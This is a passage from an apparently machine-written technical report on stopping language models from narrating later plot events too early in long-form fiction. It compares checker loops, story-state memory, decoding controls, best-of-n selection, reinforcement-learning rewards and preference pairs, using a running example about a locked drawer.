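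Removing parts of the system at the shortest story length also suggests that the checks help. Without them, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's CED rose from 0.134 to 0.684. It rose to 0.750 without the changing story state and to 0.546 without the estimates of uncertainty. In all three cases the stories became about twice as long, which the paper doesn't explain. Here the extra length can't have caused the higher scores, because it would have lowered them.

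The repair loop was also unreliable with a stronger model, GPT-5, which completed the 3,000-word stories but didn't reliably finish those of 6,000 and 12,000 words. When the checker reported many violations, the model sometimes failed to fix them, or fixed them but missed the required length. The results leave out these longer runs, so they describe only the cases where the loop worked.

### Remembering what the story has established

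NSTAgent, the chapter-by-chapter system by Wan and Chen, gives the writing model the full outline and leaves the timing of events to it. The program's main job is to keep the story state, which has three sections:

- **Characters:** where each one is, what they want, know and own, and how they relate to others. A new entry replaces the old one.
- **Past events:** completed events that the outline doesn't already mention.
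- **Future requirements:** planted clues, open questions and promises that a later chapter has to resolve. Each stays on the list until the model marks it as resolved.

After part 2, the model might add the requirement that Mara finds out what is in the drawer. Every later prompt would include this requirement, so the model would be less likely to drop the drawer from the story. But the requirement has no trigger, so it only records that she must find out eventually. The program has no rule against Mara reading the letter in part 2. If she does, the program checks the chapter's length and the update's format, then saves her new knowledge in the story state.

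Better memory may still keep some events from happening too early, since the memory agent that Ma and colleagues tested broke far fewer plot commitments than the plain model. But Wan and Chen measured only contradictions and writing quality, not whether events came too early.

### Counting contradictions in 100,000 words

CED is misleading for very long stories, because a judge that reads an entire novel doesn't list every contradiction. Wan and Chen used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to judge whole stories written by an earlier version of their system. The judge reported an average of 3.7 contradictions at 20,000 words and 9.3 at 100,000. The density of reported contradictions therefore fell by half, which would make the longer stories look more consistent than they were.

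To correct this, the researchers put a marker in the story before the last few chapters, which contain about 10,000 words. The judge reads everything, but reports a contradiction only if the later of the two conflicting passages comes after the marker:

corrected CED = contradictions that appear after the marker / (words after the marker / 10,000)

The judge now searches about the same amount of text for errors at every story length. It still checks the whole story for abandoned plot elements, but leaving out this kind of error doesn't change which system does better.

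A judge could still miss a contradiction between passages that are far apart. The researchers tested this by planting 120 contradictions, some with about 100,000 words between the two passages. The judge found all of them and put 119 in the right category. However, the planted statements were much more obvious than most real errors. The judge also reported the targeted type of error in 6 of 24 pairs of statements that didn't contradict each other, and it often listed one contradiction under several headings. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing systems than as counts of real errors.

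The new instructions also affect the scores. At 10,000 words, the marker comes before the first chapter, so the whole story counts. In a check of 20 stories, adding the marker nearly tripled the number of reported errors, and the share of those errors that were real stayed about the same. This may be one reason Wan and Chen's scores are much higher than those in other studies.

### From 10,000 to 100,000 words

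The main comparison is with a rolling summary. In that version, the model writes each chapter from the same outline and a summary of the story so far, then rewrites the summary. These are the corrected densities, counting every reported contradiction, for 100 prompts at each length except the longest, which has 50:

| Target words | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, summary | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, NSTAgent | GPT-5.6 Luna, summary | GPT-5.6 Luna, NSTAgent |
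|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.17 | 6.39 | 6.65 | 6.83 |
| 20,000 | 10.92 | 8.35 | 8.97 | 7.70 |
| 50,000 | 11.46 | 8.91 | 9.10 | 7.70 |
| 100,000 | 11.82 | 7.24 | 9.37 | 7.22 |

The rolling summary did slightly better in one case, GPT-5.6 Luna at 10,000 words, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Wan and Chen suggest that a strong model can fit most of what matters in a short story into a summary. At every longer length, NSTAgent had significantly fewer contradictions with both models. Its writing quality scores, from the same judge, were similar or slightly higher.

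The improvement is largest for facts that a summary tends to distort. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 100,000-word stories, confused names fell from 0.75 to 0.19 per 10,000 words, and contradictions in characters' memories fell by half. In one story written with the rolling summary, for example, Dr. Vale gives her birth year as 1961, the summary later changes this to "approximately 1963", and a chapter near the end gives her an exact birthday in 1963. In the NSTAgent version, her entry repeats the same year from the middle of the book onward.

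The improvement comes from both the story state and NSTAgent's tools, which let the model read, search and correct earlier chapters. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 20,000 words, removing the state raised the density from 8.35 to 9.40, and removing the tools raised it to 9.79. GPT-5.6 Luna almost never searched earlier chapters and still did better than with the summary, so the state itself probably matters more for that model.

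### When the story state preserves a mistake

A record can also make an error permanent. In one of GPT-5.6 Luna's 10,000-word stories, a priest's superior is called Bishop Armitage in the opening chapter and Bishop Haldane a few chapters later. The model saved the new name in the state, and the rest of the story used it. The judge reported 15 contradictions in this story and 6 in the version written with a rolling summary. The model had tools for looking up the original name and correcting the later chapter, but it rarely used either.

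An overrun could become permanent in the same way. Once the state records that Mara knows about their father, every later chapter starts from that fact. The story may stay consistent, but only by departing from the outline. Wan and Chen propose checking new entries against the text of earlier chapters. The program would also have to compare those entries with the later briefs to catch an overrun.

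### Which design keeps the letter out of part 2?

Only the trigger system blocks the planned letter before the model writes. ConWriter can detect it in a draft and ask for a repair, provided that the forbidden list includes it. NSTAgent mainly prevents forgetting. Their costs also differ:

| System | Model calls per story | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers | Not reported | GPT-4.1-mini judged 26% of payoffs due too early |
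| ConWriter | 33–80 for about 15,000–19,000 words | Rate of missed violations not reported |
| NSTAgent | 68 for 10,000 words, 259 for 100,000 | No check of new entries against the earlier text |

The trigger system could need many model calls. If the program used one call for each pending trigger, plus one each to write the scene, check which payoffs it delivered and extract new setups, a 40-part story with five triggers pending at a time would need 40 × (5 + 3) = 320 calls. Checking all the triggers in one call would cut this to 160.

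ConWriter made about three times as many calls as direct writing and used 3 to 13 times as many tokens. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, NSTAgent cost $0.17 for a 10,000-word story, compared with $0.02 for direct writing. At 100,000 words it cost $1.32, about the same as the rolling summary. Structured records can require far more computation. DOME, an older system that stores facts about the story in a network of linked entries, needed about 3,500 calls for 10,000 words.

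Missed errors are the other cost of checking after the fact. If a model overran in 20% of its parts and a checker caught 60% of those overruns, the share left after perfect repairs would be:

0.20 × (1 − 0.60) = 8%

That is between three and four parts of a 40-part story. The 20% figure is invented, and checking a short scene for a few named events should be easier than searching a whole story for any contradiction. But false alarms also matter in a repair loop, because each one makes the model rewrite a passage that was fine.

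The program could combine the designs by giving the writing model only the current brief and giving a separate checker the draft and the list of later events. The writing model then couldn't copy the letter from the prompt, and the checker could still catch Mara opening the drawer with an invented key. If the draft failed, the program would have to describe the problem without revealing the secret, for example by saying that the drawer must still be locked at the end. After two or three failed repairs, showing the draft to the writer would be safer than dropping the scene or saving its events in the story state.

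## Can changes to decoding stop a model at the right point?

A checker can reject a bad draft of part 2 only after the model has written it, but changes to decoding act while the model is writing. Decoding turns the model's probabilities into text, usually by drawing each token at random from them. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token instead. A program can change the probabilities before each choice, or end the text.

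No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether changes to decoding prevent overruns. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* steered a model towards more or fewer social events, but not towards a stopping point. *Avoidance Decoding for Diverse Multi-Branch Story Generation* (2025) presents a method for making the branches of a story differ. Yun and colleagues point out that most work on controlled generation treats the condition as a fixed attribute, such as topic or style, and doesn't model when a story should resolve what it has set up. The evidence below therefore comes from summaries, poems and an older story system.

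### Token limits and stop strings

A token limit ends the text after a fixed number of tokens. Suppose that in one draft Mara's brother refuses at word 300, she picks the lock at word 380, and she reads the letter at word 430. At about 0.75 words per token, different limits give these results:

| Limit | Approximate words | Where the text ends |
|---|---|---|
| 350 tokens | 260 | Before the refusal, probably in the middle of a sentence |
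| 400 tokens | 300 | On the refusal, by luck |
| 600 tokens | 450 | After the letter |

In the next draft the refusal might come at word 340, and the lucky limit would cut it off.

*Controlling Summarization Length Through EOS Token Weighting* (Stergiadis, Belligoli and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of cutting news summaries from two small models at 250 characters. The cut raised the share of summaries that didn't end with a punctuation mark from 7.0% to 16.2% for T5-base and from 4.6% to 11.6% for Llama-2-7B. Only 9.8% and 7.6% of the summaries, respectively, had been over the limit, so nearly every summary that the cut shortened lost its proper ending.

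Wan and Chen avoid this by rejecting any chapter that stops at the token limit, even if its word count is acceptable. For reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, the limit also counts the reasoning, according to *openai chat completions*, a third-party list of settings. A model that reasons at length about Mara may therefore have few tokens left for the scene.

A stop string ends the text as soon as the model writes a particular sequence of characters. OpenAI allows up to four stop strings and leaves them out of the returned text, according to a definition that a user quotes in the forum thread *Does gpt 5.4 not support "stop" sequences with the chat.completions api?* The string "Part 3" would stop a model that starts a new heading, but not one that goes straight from the refusal to the lock. The string "opened the drawer" would miss "the drawer slid open" and would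 wrongly end the text at "She had never opened the drawer."

A writer can also ask the model to write a marker after the refusal and use that marker as the stop string. This only helps if the model writes the marker in the right place, which takes much the same judgment as ending the text there.

Some newer models don't accept stop strings. Users report getting errors when they try them with GPT-5.4 and, in *Stop sequence doesn't work with gpt-5.1-chat-latest*, with an earlier chat model. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* says that support for settings varies between models, particularly newer reasoning models. The loss is small, because a program can delete everything after the marker once the text is finished. The writer still pays for the deleted words.

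### Making the model more or less likely to stop

A more direct control changes the score of the end-of-sequence token. A model gives every token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Adding 2 to one token's score multiplies its odds by e², or about 7.4:

new probability = 7.4 × *p* / (7.4 × *p* + 1 − *p*)

Suppose the model has a 10% chance of stopping right after the brother's refusal, and a 1% chance after each of the ten sentences before it. These numbers are invented. The increase raises the 10% to 45%, but it also raises each 1% to 7%:

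| End-of-sequence score | Stops before the refusal | Stops at the refusal | Runs on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 10% | 9% | 81% |
| Raised by 2 | 51% | 22% | 27% |
| Token forbidden | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Raising the score makes the right ending more than twice as likely, but half the drafts then stop too soon. To prevent that, the increase would have to apply only after the refusal, which would require detecting the refusal first.

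The last row shows how a decoding setting can cause an overrun. Stergiadis and colleagues mention that a common way to control length is to forbid the end-of-sequence token and cut the text at the desired number of tokens. A minimum length also forbids that token, but only until the text reaches the minimum. If the brother refuses at word 300 and the minimum is 500 words, the model has to keep writing even if it would have stopped there, and it may have Mara pick the lock.

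Software for open models includes built-in versions of this control. For example, the MindNLP programming library has a setting that raises the end-of-sequence score exponentially. *Beyond Truncation* (2026) describes a method that raises the score according to the length of the text and the model's uncertainty about the next token. The researchers also tried a term based on meaning but dropped it because it changed the chosen token at only 12 of 24,021 steps.

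The paper proves that, with greedy decoding, the method can only return the beginning of the text the model would have written anyway. This is enough if the model's draft has the brother refuse and Mara then pick the lock, because the first half of that draft is a good part 2. The method can't repair a draft in which he hands over the key, because no beginning of that draft contains a refusal.

The stopping rule also ignores how much probability the model assigns to ending at that point. The method raises the end-of-sequence token's score in proportion to the gap between that score and the top token's, so the size of the gap cancels out. This may help trim long-winded answers, but it could end a scene while the brother is still drying a plate.

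### Adding a controller

A controller is a second, usually much smaller model that judges where the text is heading. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, trained one to estimate whether the finished text will meet a condition, given only its beginning. At each step, the program multiplies two numbers for every candidate token:

new probability of a token ∝ model's probability × controller's estimate that the finished text will meet the condition

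The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", because the program then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the condition is that the text covers the whole brief and goes no further. Just after the refusal, with only three candidates and invented numbers, the calculation might be:

| Next token | Model's probability | Controller's estimate | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
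| End-of-sequence | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 25% |
| "Mara" | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 45% |
| "Outside" | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 30% |

The chance of stopping rises from 10% to 25%. Before the refusal, a good controller would give the end-of-sequence token an estimate near zero, because stopping there would leave the brief unfinished. This solves the main problem with raising the token's score everywhere. A controller can also make the brother less likely to reach for the key, which changing the stopping point cannot do.

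Yang and Klein trained a controller by labeling complete texts according to whether they met the condition, then giving every beginning of a text the same label as the whole. A controller for briefs would therefore need many examples of parts that stop correctly and parts that overrun.

Their poetry experiment comes closest to testing a stopping point. GPT-2 Medium had to complete couplets from Shakespeare's sonnets with a line that kept the meter, rhymed, and ended its sentence on the tenth syllable. The plain model never met all three requirements, a fine-tuned version did so 21% of the time, and the version with controllers 44%. But those controllers received the number of syllables left in the line, and there is no comparable count when the stopping point is a story event such as a brother's refusal.

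The method also gives no guarantee, because the controller can be wrong about a text and the program saves time by checking only the 200 most likely tokens.

### How DOC followed its outline

DOC, the 2022 story system by Yang and colleagues, used such a controller to keep prose close to an outline. It first expanded a short outline into three levels, splitting each item into two to five smaller events. OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters, then wrote the story, guided by a controller with only 350 million.

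The researchers trained the controller to detect whether the beginning of a passage matched a summary. Some of the training examples resembled overruns. To make them, the researchers took a passage that matched its summary, cut it at the end of a sentence, and continued it with text from elsewhere in the same story. After the join, the passage no longer matched, and the controller had to detect this. For example, a passage about Mara's question might continue with the letter, although the added text could also come from an earlier part of the story.

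For each of the smallest outline items, DOC worked like this:

1. It wrote eight candidate passages of 64 tokens (about 50 words) and kept the best, according to two models that scored relevance to the outline and coherence.
2. If it needed another passage for the same item, it made the controller stronger.
3. Once a passage had scored above a threshold, it wrote one more. If the new passage didn't score higher, DOC ended the item at the previous one and moved on.
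4. It moved on after eight passages in any case.

The threshold was a combined log-probability of −0.5, or a probability of about 0.61. This rule measures whether a passage fits the outline item, not whether the event is over. If the passage with Mara's question scored 0.8 and the passage with the refusal scored 0.7, DOC would discard the refusal and start on the next item.

Human readers compared DOC with Re³, the earlier system by some of the same researchers. Both used OPT-175B and started from the same top-level outlines. Three people judged each pair of passages, which were 1,000 to 1,500 words long and came from 20 stories. They could approve of both passages or neither:

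| Readers' judgment | Re³ | DOC |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent plot | 45.1% | 67.6% |
| Relevant to the outline item | 37.1% | 65.3% |
| Interesting | 39.4% | 60.1% |

DOC was clearly better on all three, though the readers often disagreed with one another. In a separate test, 20 people edited the plans themselves. DOC's passages matched their intentions better in 80% of comparisons, and Re³'s did in 17%.

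These results combine the effects of the longer outline and the controller. Yang and colleagues also tested ten stories with only the controller switched off. The share of passages relevant to the top-level outline item fell from 73.5% to 52.0%, and the share of the smallest outline items whose event took place fell from 58.5% to 37.8%. The controller helped the text follow the outline. It may also have made the stories slightly less interesting, but that difference could be due to chance.

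The figure of 58.5% does not measure overruns, because annotators counted an event as present if it occurred in the right passage or in the one just before or after it. If Mara picked the lock one passage too early, that would still count as a success.

### Why newer systems rarely use a controller

DOC needed to change the probabilities at every token. The version of GPT-3 that OpenAI offered at the time would have required a new request for each token, and the model would have had to reprocess the whole prompt each time. A 400-word part would have taken about 530 requests. Yang and colleagues used OPT-175B instead because they could run it with software that kept the earlier calculations in memory. Even so, DOC was two to three times slower than Re³, mostly because the researchers hadn't optimized this step.

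Access to token probabilities has since become more restricted for some commercial models. The thread *Does o1-mini officially support the "stop" parameter?* quotes documentation stating that users can neither see nor adjust token probabilities in OpenAI's reasoning models, and *openai chat completions* lists the same restrictions. A writer using such a model can't raise the end-of-sequence score or add a controller.

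Newer story systems therefore mostly rely on prompts and checks. Wan and Chen's program, for example, doesn't need the probabilities. *Planning Beyond Text* focuses on the plan and represents it as a graph, partly because an early mistake in systems like DOC can spread to everything that follows.

Researchers can still change the scores in open models that they run themselves. Hugging Face's *Utilities for Generation* documents functions for doing this. Researchers could therefore train a controller on real overruns today, but it is unknown whether it would work better than a good prompt with a recent model.

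### Choosing the best of several drafts

Sampling several drafts and keeping the best one works with any model. Suppose a program asks for four versions of part 2, and a judge lists the events in each. A simple score subtracts the overrun share from the coverage:

| Draft | Coverage | Overrun share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: he refuses, then she picks the lock and reads the letter | 3/3 | 2/5 | 0.60 |
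| B: she finds the drawer and goes to bed | 1/3 | 0 | 0.33 |
| C: he refuses and the text ends | 3/3 | 0 | 1.00 |
| D: he hands over the key and she reads the letter | 2/3 | 2/5 | 0.27 |

The program keeps draft C. Without C, it would choose A, although A gives away the letter. Under a stricter rule that rejects any later event, it would choose B, which leaves out most of the brief. The best solution would be to cut A off after the refusal.

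More drafts improve the odds. If each draft has a 40% chance of being right, and the drafts are independent, the chance that at least one of four is right is:

1 − 0.6⁴ = 87%

But if each draft has only a 5% chance of success because the prompt strongly suggests the letter, the chance that at least one succeeds is 19% with four drafts and 56% with sixteen. In that case, rewriting the brief would probably help more than generating extra drafts.

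The judge's mistakes also matter. Suppose it wrongly accepts 10% of bad drafts and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones. If 40% of drafts are good, it accepts 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 42% of all drafts, and one in seven accepted drafts is bad.

Writing and judging four drafts takes eight calls per part, or 320 for a 40-part story, compared with 40 for single drafts without a check. Writing one draft at a time and stopping at the first that the judge accepts takes fewer calls. With the same 42% acceptance rate and a maximum of four attempts, this averages about 2.1 drafts per part, or roughly 170 calls for the whole story, including judging. The judge can also be a cheaper model.

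Existing models for ranking stories aren't designed for this job. In *StoryAlign*, Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested how often models could pick the preferred story out of four, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. GPT-4o did best among the existing models, at 66.3%, and a model the researchers trained for this task reached 75.0%. They also had Llama-3.1-70B write 16 stories for each of about 100 premises and used different ranking models to choose one. When the choices differed, people usually preferred the new model's choice.

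Their five criteria were coherence, creativity, characterization, fluency and relevance to the premise. None of them penalizes a part for telling too much of the story, so a ranking model of this kind could well choose the draft in which Mara reads the letter.

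## Can fine-tuning teach a model to keep to its part?

Choosing the best of several drafts doesn't change the model, so it will produce the same kinds of bad drafts for the next part. Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on selected material, could make good drafts more common. It can use the same three methods as post-training: supervised training on example texts, reinforcement learning with scores for the model's own texts, and preference training on pairs of texts.

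For part 2 of Mara's story, an example text would show the brother refusing and the part ending there, but it wouldn't show an overrun. A reward can penalize an overrun if the scoring detects it. A pair can show both the good ending and the overrun. No published study appears to have used any of these methods specifically to prevent overruns, so the evidence comes from work on following plans and on story quality.

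### Learning from 6,000 books

*Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* describes a model that learned to write books from plans. Its four authors work for Pageshift Entertainment, a company that builds such models. They took about 6,000 public-domain books from Project Gutenberg and had language models work backwards from the finished text:

1. Divide each chapter into scenes, summarize every scene in bullet points, and score it on seven qualities, such as action, dialogue and pacing.
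2. Combine the scene summaries into a summary of the chapter.
3. Condense the chapters into a plan of the whole book, with its story arcs, main characters, world rules and style.
4. Write a request that a user might have made for this book.

Training runs in the opposite direction. The model gets the request and learns to write the book plan, then the chapter plans, and finally the original text. The plans make up 39% of the training text, so the model gets a lot of practice at planning as well as writing prose.

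If Mara's story were one of these books, the book plan would already mention that the father is alive. The plan for her second chapter would end with the refusal, and so would the chapter. Each book therefore gives the model many examples of an author who knows what happens later and holds it back. But the plans are derived from the chapters, so they always match. The training data contains no chapter that runs past its plan, so the model never learns how to continue after one.

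The team started from a base model, Ministral 3 14B Base. They argue that assistant training discourages withholding information and delaying a resolution, which is a suspected cause of early endings. While the model writes, a program also enforces the order of the plans and chapters. The model can't start chapter 6 before finishing chapter 5, but it could still narrate chapter 6's events under the chapter 5 heading.

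### How closely did the chapters follow their plans?

The researchers tested the model on 360 new prompts and scored how well each chapter followed its plan, on a scale from 1 to 7. They converted the scores to percentages, with 1 as 0% and 7 as 100%:

| Chapter | Plan-following score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% |
| 2 | 65.4% |
| Last chapter evaluated | 50.8% |

The scores after chapter 1 ranged from 37.2% to 65.5% and trended downward. The researchers call this level of adherence "insufficient for reliable book-length generation". Very long outputs also degenerated into endless repetition.

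A score of 50.8% is about 4 on the original scale, so it doesn't mean the chapter narrated half of its planned events. The score also doesn't measure overruns separately, and the researchers describe the decline mainly as missing planned content. They report no plan-following scores for other models or for the same model before training, so it is unclear how much the training helped.

The model seems to have kept drawing on the plan, since a large share of its attention went to the plans and the earlier text even in later chapters. But attention shows only which text the model draws on, and a model can draw on a plan to write the wrong event.

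### A test of open mysteries

The Pageshift model passed a test called "Mystery remains unresolved" with 32% of its first chapters, compared with 16% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 7% for GPT-5.5 and 6% for Claude Opus 4.8. The test measures something narrower than premature resolution, so this is only indirect evidence that the model is less prone to resolving stories too early.

A model first looks for questions in the opening twelve paragraphs. The chapter passes if it raises a question about something important, such as a character's goal, and a follow-up question comes in the same paragraph or one of the next two. Suppose Mara asks what is in the drawer, asks again when her brother hesitates, and reads the letter in paragraph 13. That chapter could pass. If he refuses and she walks out without another word, the chapter could fail even though the mystery is unsolved. The result suggests that the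 model's characters keep asking questions, but the model may still answer them too early. The company also designed the test.

### Rewarding plans that predict the real next chapter

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt, and there is no simple way to score a chapter. Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, got around this by using published books as the standard. They took 30 books from 2024 or later and trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to plan the next chapter:

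1. The planner gets a sketch of the whole story, a summary of the chapters so far, notes on the characters, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one.
2. It reasons about this material and writes a more detailed plan.
3. A frozen copy of the original model measures how well it can predict the real next chapter, with and without the plan.
4. The planner gets a higher reward the more its plan helps.

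The measure of prediction is perplexity, which is lower when the model finds the text less surprising:

improvement = (1 − perplexity with the plan / perplexity without it) × 100

A plan that lowers the perplexity from 10 to 9.8 improves it by 2% and earns the full reward of 1. An improvement between 1% and 2% earns 0.9, one between 0.05% and 1% earns 0.5, and anything less earns nothing. Before training, the plans made prediction 0.06% worse on average.

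The frozen model then wrote chapters from the plans, and people who work in creative writing compared them with chapters from three other setups. The table gives the estimated chance that a reader prefers the chapter from the trained planner:

| Compared with | Overall | Plot | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model without a detailed plan | 76.5% | 52.9% | 81.2% |
| Same model with an untrained planner | 64.7% | 62.5% | 70.6% |
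| Model fine-tuned to write the real chapters | 90.0% | 89.5% | 84.2% |

Each row is based on only 20 comparisons. The fine-tuned model did worst, and its chapters were very repetitive. It was trained on only about 1,000 chapters, and Gurung and Lapata think a much larger dataset would help. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about how well supervised training on thousands of books would work.

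The reward gives the planner some reason to keep later events out. If the plan for part 2 includes the letter, the frozen model will expect the letter, and a real chapter that ends on the refusal will surprise it more. But the stopping point itself hardly affects the score. Suppose the real chapter has 2,000 tokens and a bad plan halves the probability of the end-of-sequence token. Even if the score includes that token, the perplexity rises by a factor of only:

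2^(1/2,000) ≈ 1.00035

That is a change of 0.035%, less than the smallest improvement that earns a reward. The model that writes the prose also gets no training and sees the sketch of the whole story, so it can write past its assigned part even when the plan is good.

### Contrasting the chapter with a different one

The original reward had another weakness. Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2025), in *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks*, found that the planner drifted towards generic writing advice, such as that the chapter should be interesting. They therefore subtracted a penalty for plans that also helped to predict a random chapter from another book:

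reward = improvement for the real next chapter − γ × improvement for the random chapter

Here γ sets the size of the penalty. The vocabulary of the final plans became about three times as varied.

The paper is mainly about reducing the computation that reasoning requires. The model replaces some of its written reasoning with latent reasoning, which passes lists of numbers from step to step instead of words. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the average on this reward from 0.067 to 0.666. The version with latent reasoning reached 0.478, achieving 69% of that gain with 193 generated tokens per plan instead of 721. Human readers ranked the methods in the same order.

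Replacing the chapter from another book with a later chapter from the same book could make the contrast relevant to scope. A plan for part 2 that mentions the letter would then lose reward because it makes part 4 easier to predict. One difficulty with this proposal is that any good plan for part 2 names Mara and her brother, which also helps to predict part 4, so γ would have to be small enough not to penalize that.

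### Could a reward for completeness make overruns worse?

In *Retell, Reward, Repeat*, Liu, Muston and colleagues (2026) rewarded story structure directly. Their task uses five-sentence stories in which one event has changed, and the model has to rewrite the ending to fit. In a story about Kimmy's trip to Paris, the changed event is a plane crash that kills everyone on board. A Llama model with supervised training still had the passengers visit museums, because it had mostly learned to copy the original ending. After reinforcement learning, the model wrote about the discovery of the wreckage instead.

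The reward comes from a theory by the literary scholar Tzvetan Todorov, who divided stories into five stages: a stable situation, a disruption, someone's recognition of it, an attempt to put it right, and a new stable situation. An LLM judge gives each story a score for narrativity, meaning how much of this structure it contains:

score = the smaller of (stages present + 1) and 5

A story without a disruption scores 1. The model writes 16 endings for each prompt, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

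The researchers tested three small models and used a different judge, Gemini 3 Flash, for the final results. Completeness here means keeping all the key stages of the original story. The overall score is the lowest of three ratings, for logic, rational connection between events, and completeness:

| Model | Training | Narrativity (1–5) | Completeness (1–3) | Overall (1–3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 4.35 | 2.53 | 2.08 |
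| | Supervised | 4.69 | 2.93 | 2.26 |
| | Narrativity reward | 4.73 | 2.74 | 2.55 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 4.55 | 2.76 | 1.94 |
| | Supervised | 4.69 | 2.93 | 2.32 |
| | Narrativity reward | 4.89 | 2.71 | 2.52 |
| Olmo-3-7B | None | 4.33 | 2.40 | 2.22 |
| | Supervised | 4.65 | 2.91 | 2.21 |
| | Narrativity reward | 4.90 | 2.60 | 2.43 |

All three models scored best overall when trained with the narrativity reward. In a blind test with Llama, the only reader, who was one of the researchers, preferred the stories from this training to those from supervised training 72% of the time.

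This reward makes sense for whole stories, but it could encourage a model to write past the end of its part in a longer one. Suppose part 2 opens with Mara already tugging at the locked drawer and should end on the refusal. A draft that stops there has a disruption, a recognition and an attempt, so it scores 4. A draft that continues until her brother gives in and she accepts the news about their father adds a new stable situation and scores 5. If half of the 16 drafts stop at the refusal and half resolve the quarrel, the average score is 4.5, and training favors the drafts that resolve it.

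Liu and colleagues partly avoided this problem by allowing full marks for four stages, so that cliffhangers weren't punished. A part 2 that starts with a quiet evening in the study could end on the refusal and still score 5. The risk is greatest for parts in the middle of a story, which often start after something has gone wrong.

The trained Qwen and Olmo models may have overshot, scoring about 4.9 for narrativity while the human-written endings scored 4.72. But the study doesn't measure whether models write past their assigned part, because its five-sentence stories have no later parts. Completeness didn't rise consistently, and fell slightly for Qwen.

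The danger disappears if completeness is measured against the brief instead of a whole story, which makes it the same as coverage. The reward would then also have to include a penalty, such as the overrun share, for events from later in the story.

### Scoring one chapter at a time

*Rewarding Creativity* (2026), another paper on reinforcement learning, comes closer to writing from a brief. It describes a reward model that compares continuations of a story and outputs a preference with an explanation, using adherence to the outline as one of its criteria. This would help keep a model to its part only if the reward model counts extra events as departures from the outline.

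Wan and Chen trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on single chapters. The model gets a story state and a chapter plan, writes eight versions of the chapter, and learns from the judges' scores. The judges score only the new chapter and are not allowed to penalize it for flaws in earlier chapters unless it repeats them.

That is fair to the new chapter, but it can let an overrun go unpenalized. If Mara reads the letter too early, in part 2, the contradiction appears only in part 3, so part 3 loses marks for consistency. Checking each draft against the later briefs would put the penalty on the part that overran.

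When a reward combines several scores, the one with the largest numbers can dominate. To prevent this, *LongWriter-Zero* (2025), which trains a model to write very long texts, puts its scores for length, format and writing quality on a common scale before combining them. A reward for briefs would need a similar balance between coverage, length and the overrun penalty.

### A proposal for preference pairs

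Preference training could target the stopping point more directly than the other methods. Each training pair would contain a preferred text that stops where the brief ends and a rejected text that continues into the next part. Searches found no study that trains a model on such pairs, so the construction described below is a proposal.

For part 2, a program could build a pair like this:

1. Have the model write drafts from the brief, and keep one that covers all three events and ends on the refusal.
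2. Remove the end-of-sequence token from a copy and let the model continue.
3. Stop soon after a judge finds an event from a later brief, such as Mara picking the lock.
4. Use the original as the preferred text and the longer copy as the rejected one.

The usual training method is direct preference optimization (DPO). Its loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, appears in *Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models* (2026), a study of models that work with images as well as text. Applied to Mara's pair, it is:

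loss = −log σ(β × [log(*P*(stops) / *P*₀(stops)) − log(*P*(runs on) / *P*₀(runs on))])

*P* is the probability that the model assigns to a whole text, and *P*₀ is the probability that a frozen copy made before training assigns to the same text. σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the model responds to the difference.

Both texts are identical up to the refusal, so everything before it cancels out. What remains is the choice between ending the text and going on to the lock. Suppose training raises the probability of stopping there from 10% to 40%, and makes the continuation a quarter as likely as before. With β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to:

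−log σ(0.1 × [log 4 + log 4]) ≈ 0.56

This works only if the calculation includes the end-of-sequence token, as it does in *Q-Reflector* (2026), a study of models that check actions on a computer screen. Without that token, the preferred text would be only the shared opening. Training could then make this particular continuation less likely, but it wouldn't teach the model to stop.

### What else the pairs would need

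If every preferred text is shorter than the rejected one, the model may simply learn to write less. It may also learn that Mara should never pick the lock, even in part 3. A balanced set would include pairs like these:

| Brief | Preferred text | Rejected text |
|---|---|---|
| Part 2 | He refuses, and the text ends | He refuses, then she picks the lock |
| Part 2 | A long conversation that ends in the refusal | A short scene in which he hands over the key |
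| Part 2 | He refuses, and the text ends | The text ends before she asks him |
| Part 2 | He refuses and dries one plate for too long | He refuses and says Dad doesn't want her in there |
| Parts 2 and 3 in one brief | He refuses, then she picks the lock | He refuses, and the text ends |

The first and last rows use the same two texts in opposite roles, so the model can get both right only by using the brief. The row about Dad deals with early disclosure. The closest work on this is *Living the Novel* (2025), which describes characters from novels that readers can talk to. An ordinary search of the book can return passages from later chapters and spoil the plot, so the researchers trained the characters on when to talk about something and what to leave out.

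The rejected continuation should be short. Making each token of a 200-token continuation 1% less likely affects the loss more than raising the probability of stopping from 10% to 40% (a change in log-probability of 2.0 against 1.4). The model could therefore improve its score mostly by avoiding the wording of one lock-picking scene.

Preference pairs can also teach a model to go beyond its part. In an example from *Beyond Task-Oriented and Chitchat Dialogues* (2025), a customer asks whether a hotel has free Wi-Fi. The rejected reply only says yes, while the preferred one also offers to book a room. This is good service, but in fiction the same habit might lead a model to have Mara's brother answer her question and then fetch the key. Even pairs made for fiction don't necessarily teach a model to keep to its part. Xia and colleagues built some of theirs by contrasting the output of large models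 with that of small ones, or original stories with versions that have a rewritten beginning or ending.

### Can preference training damage the ability to stop?

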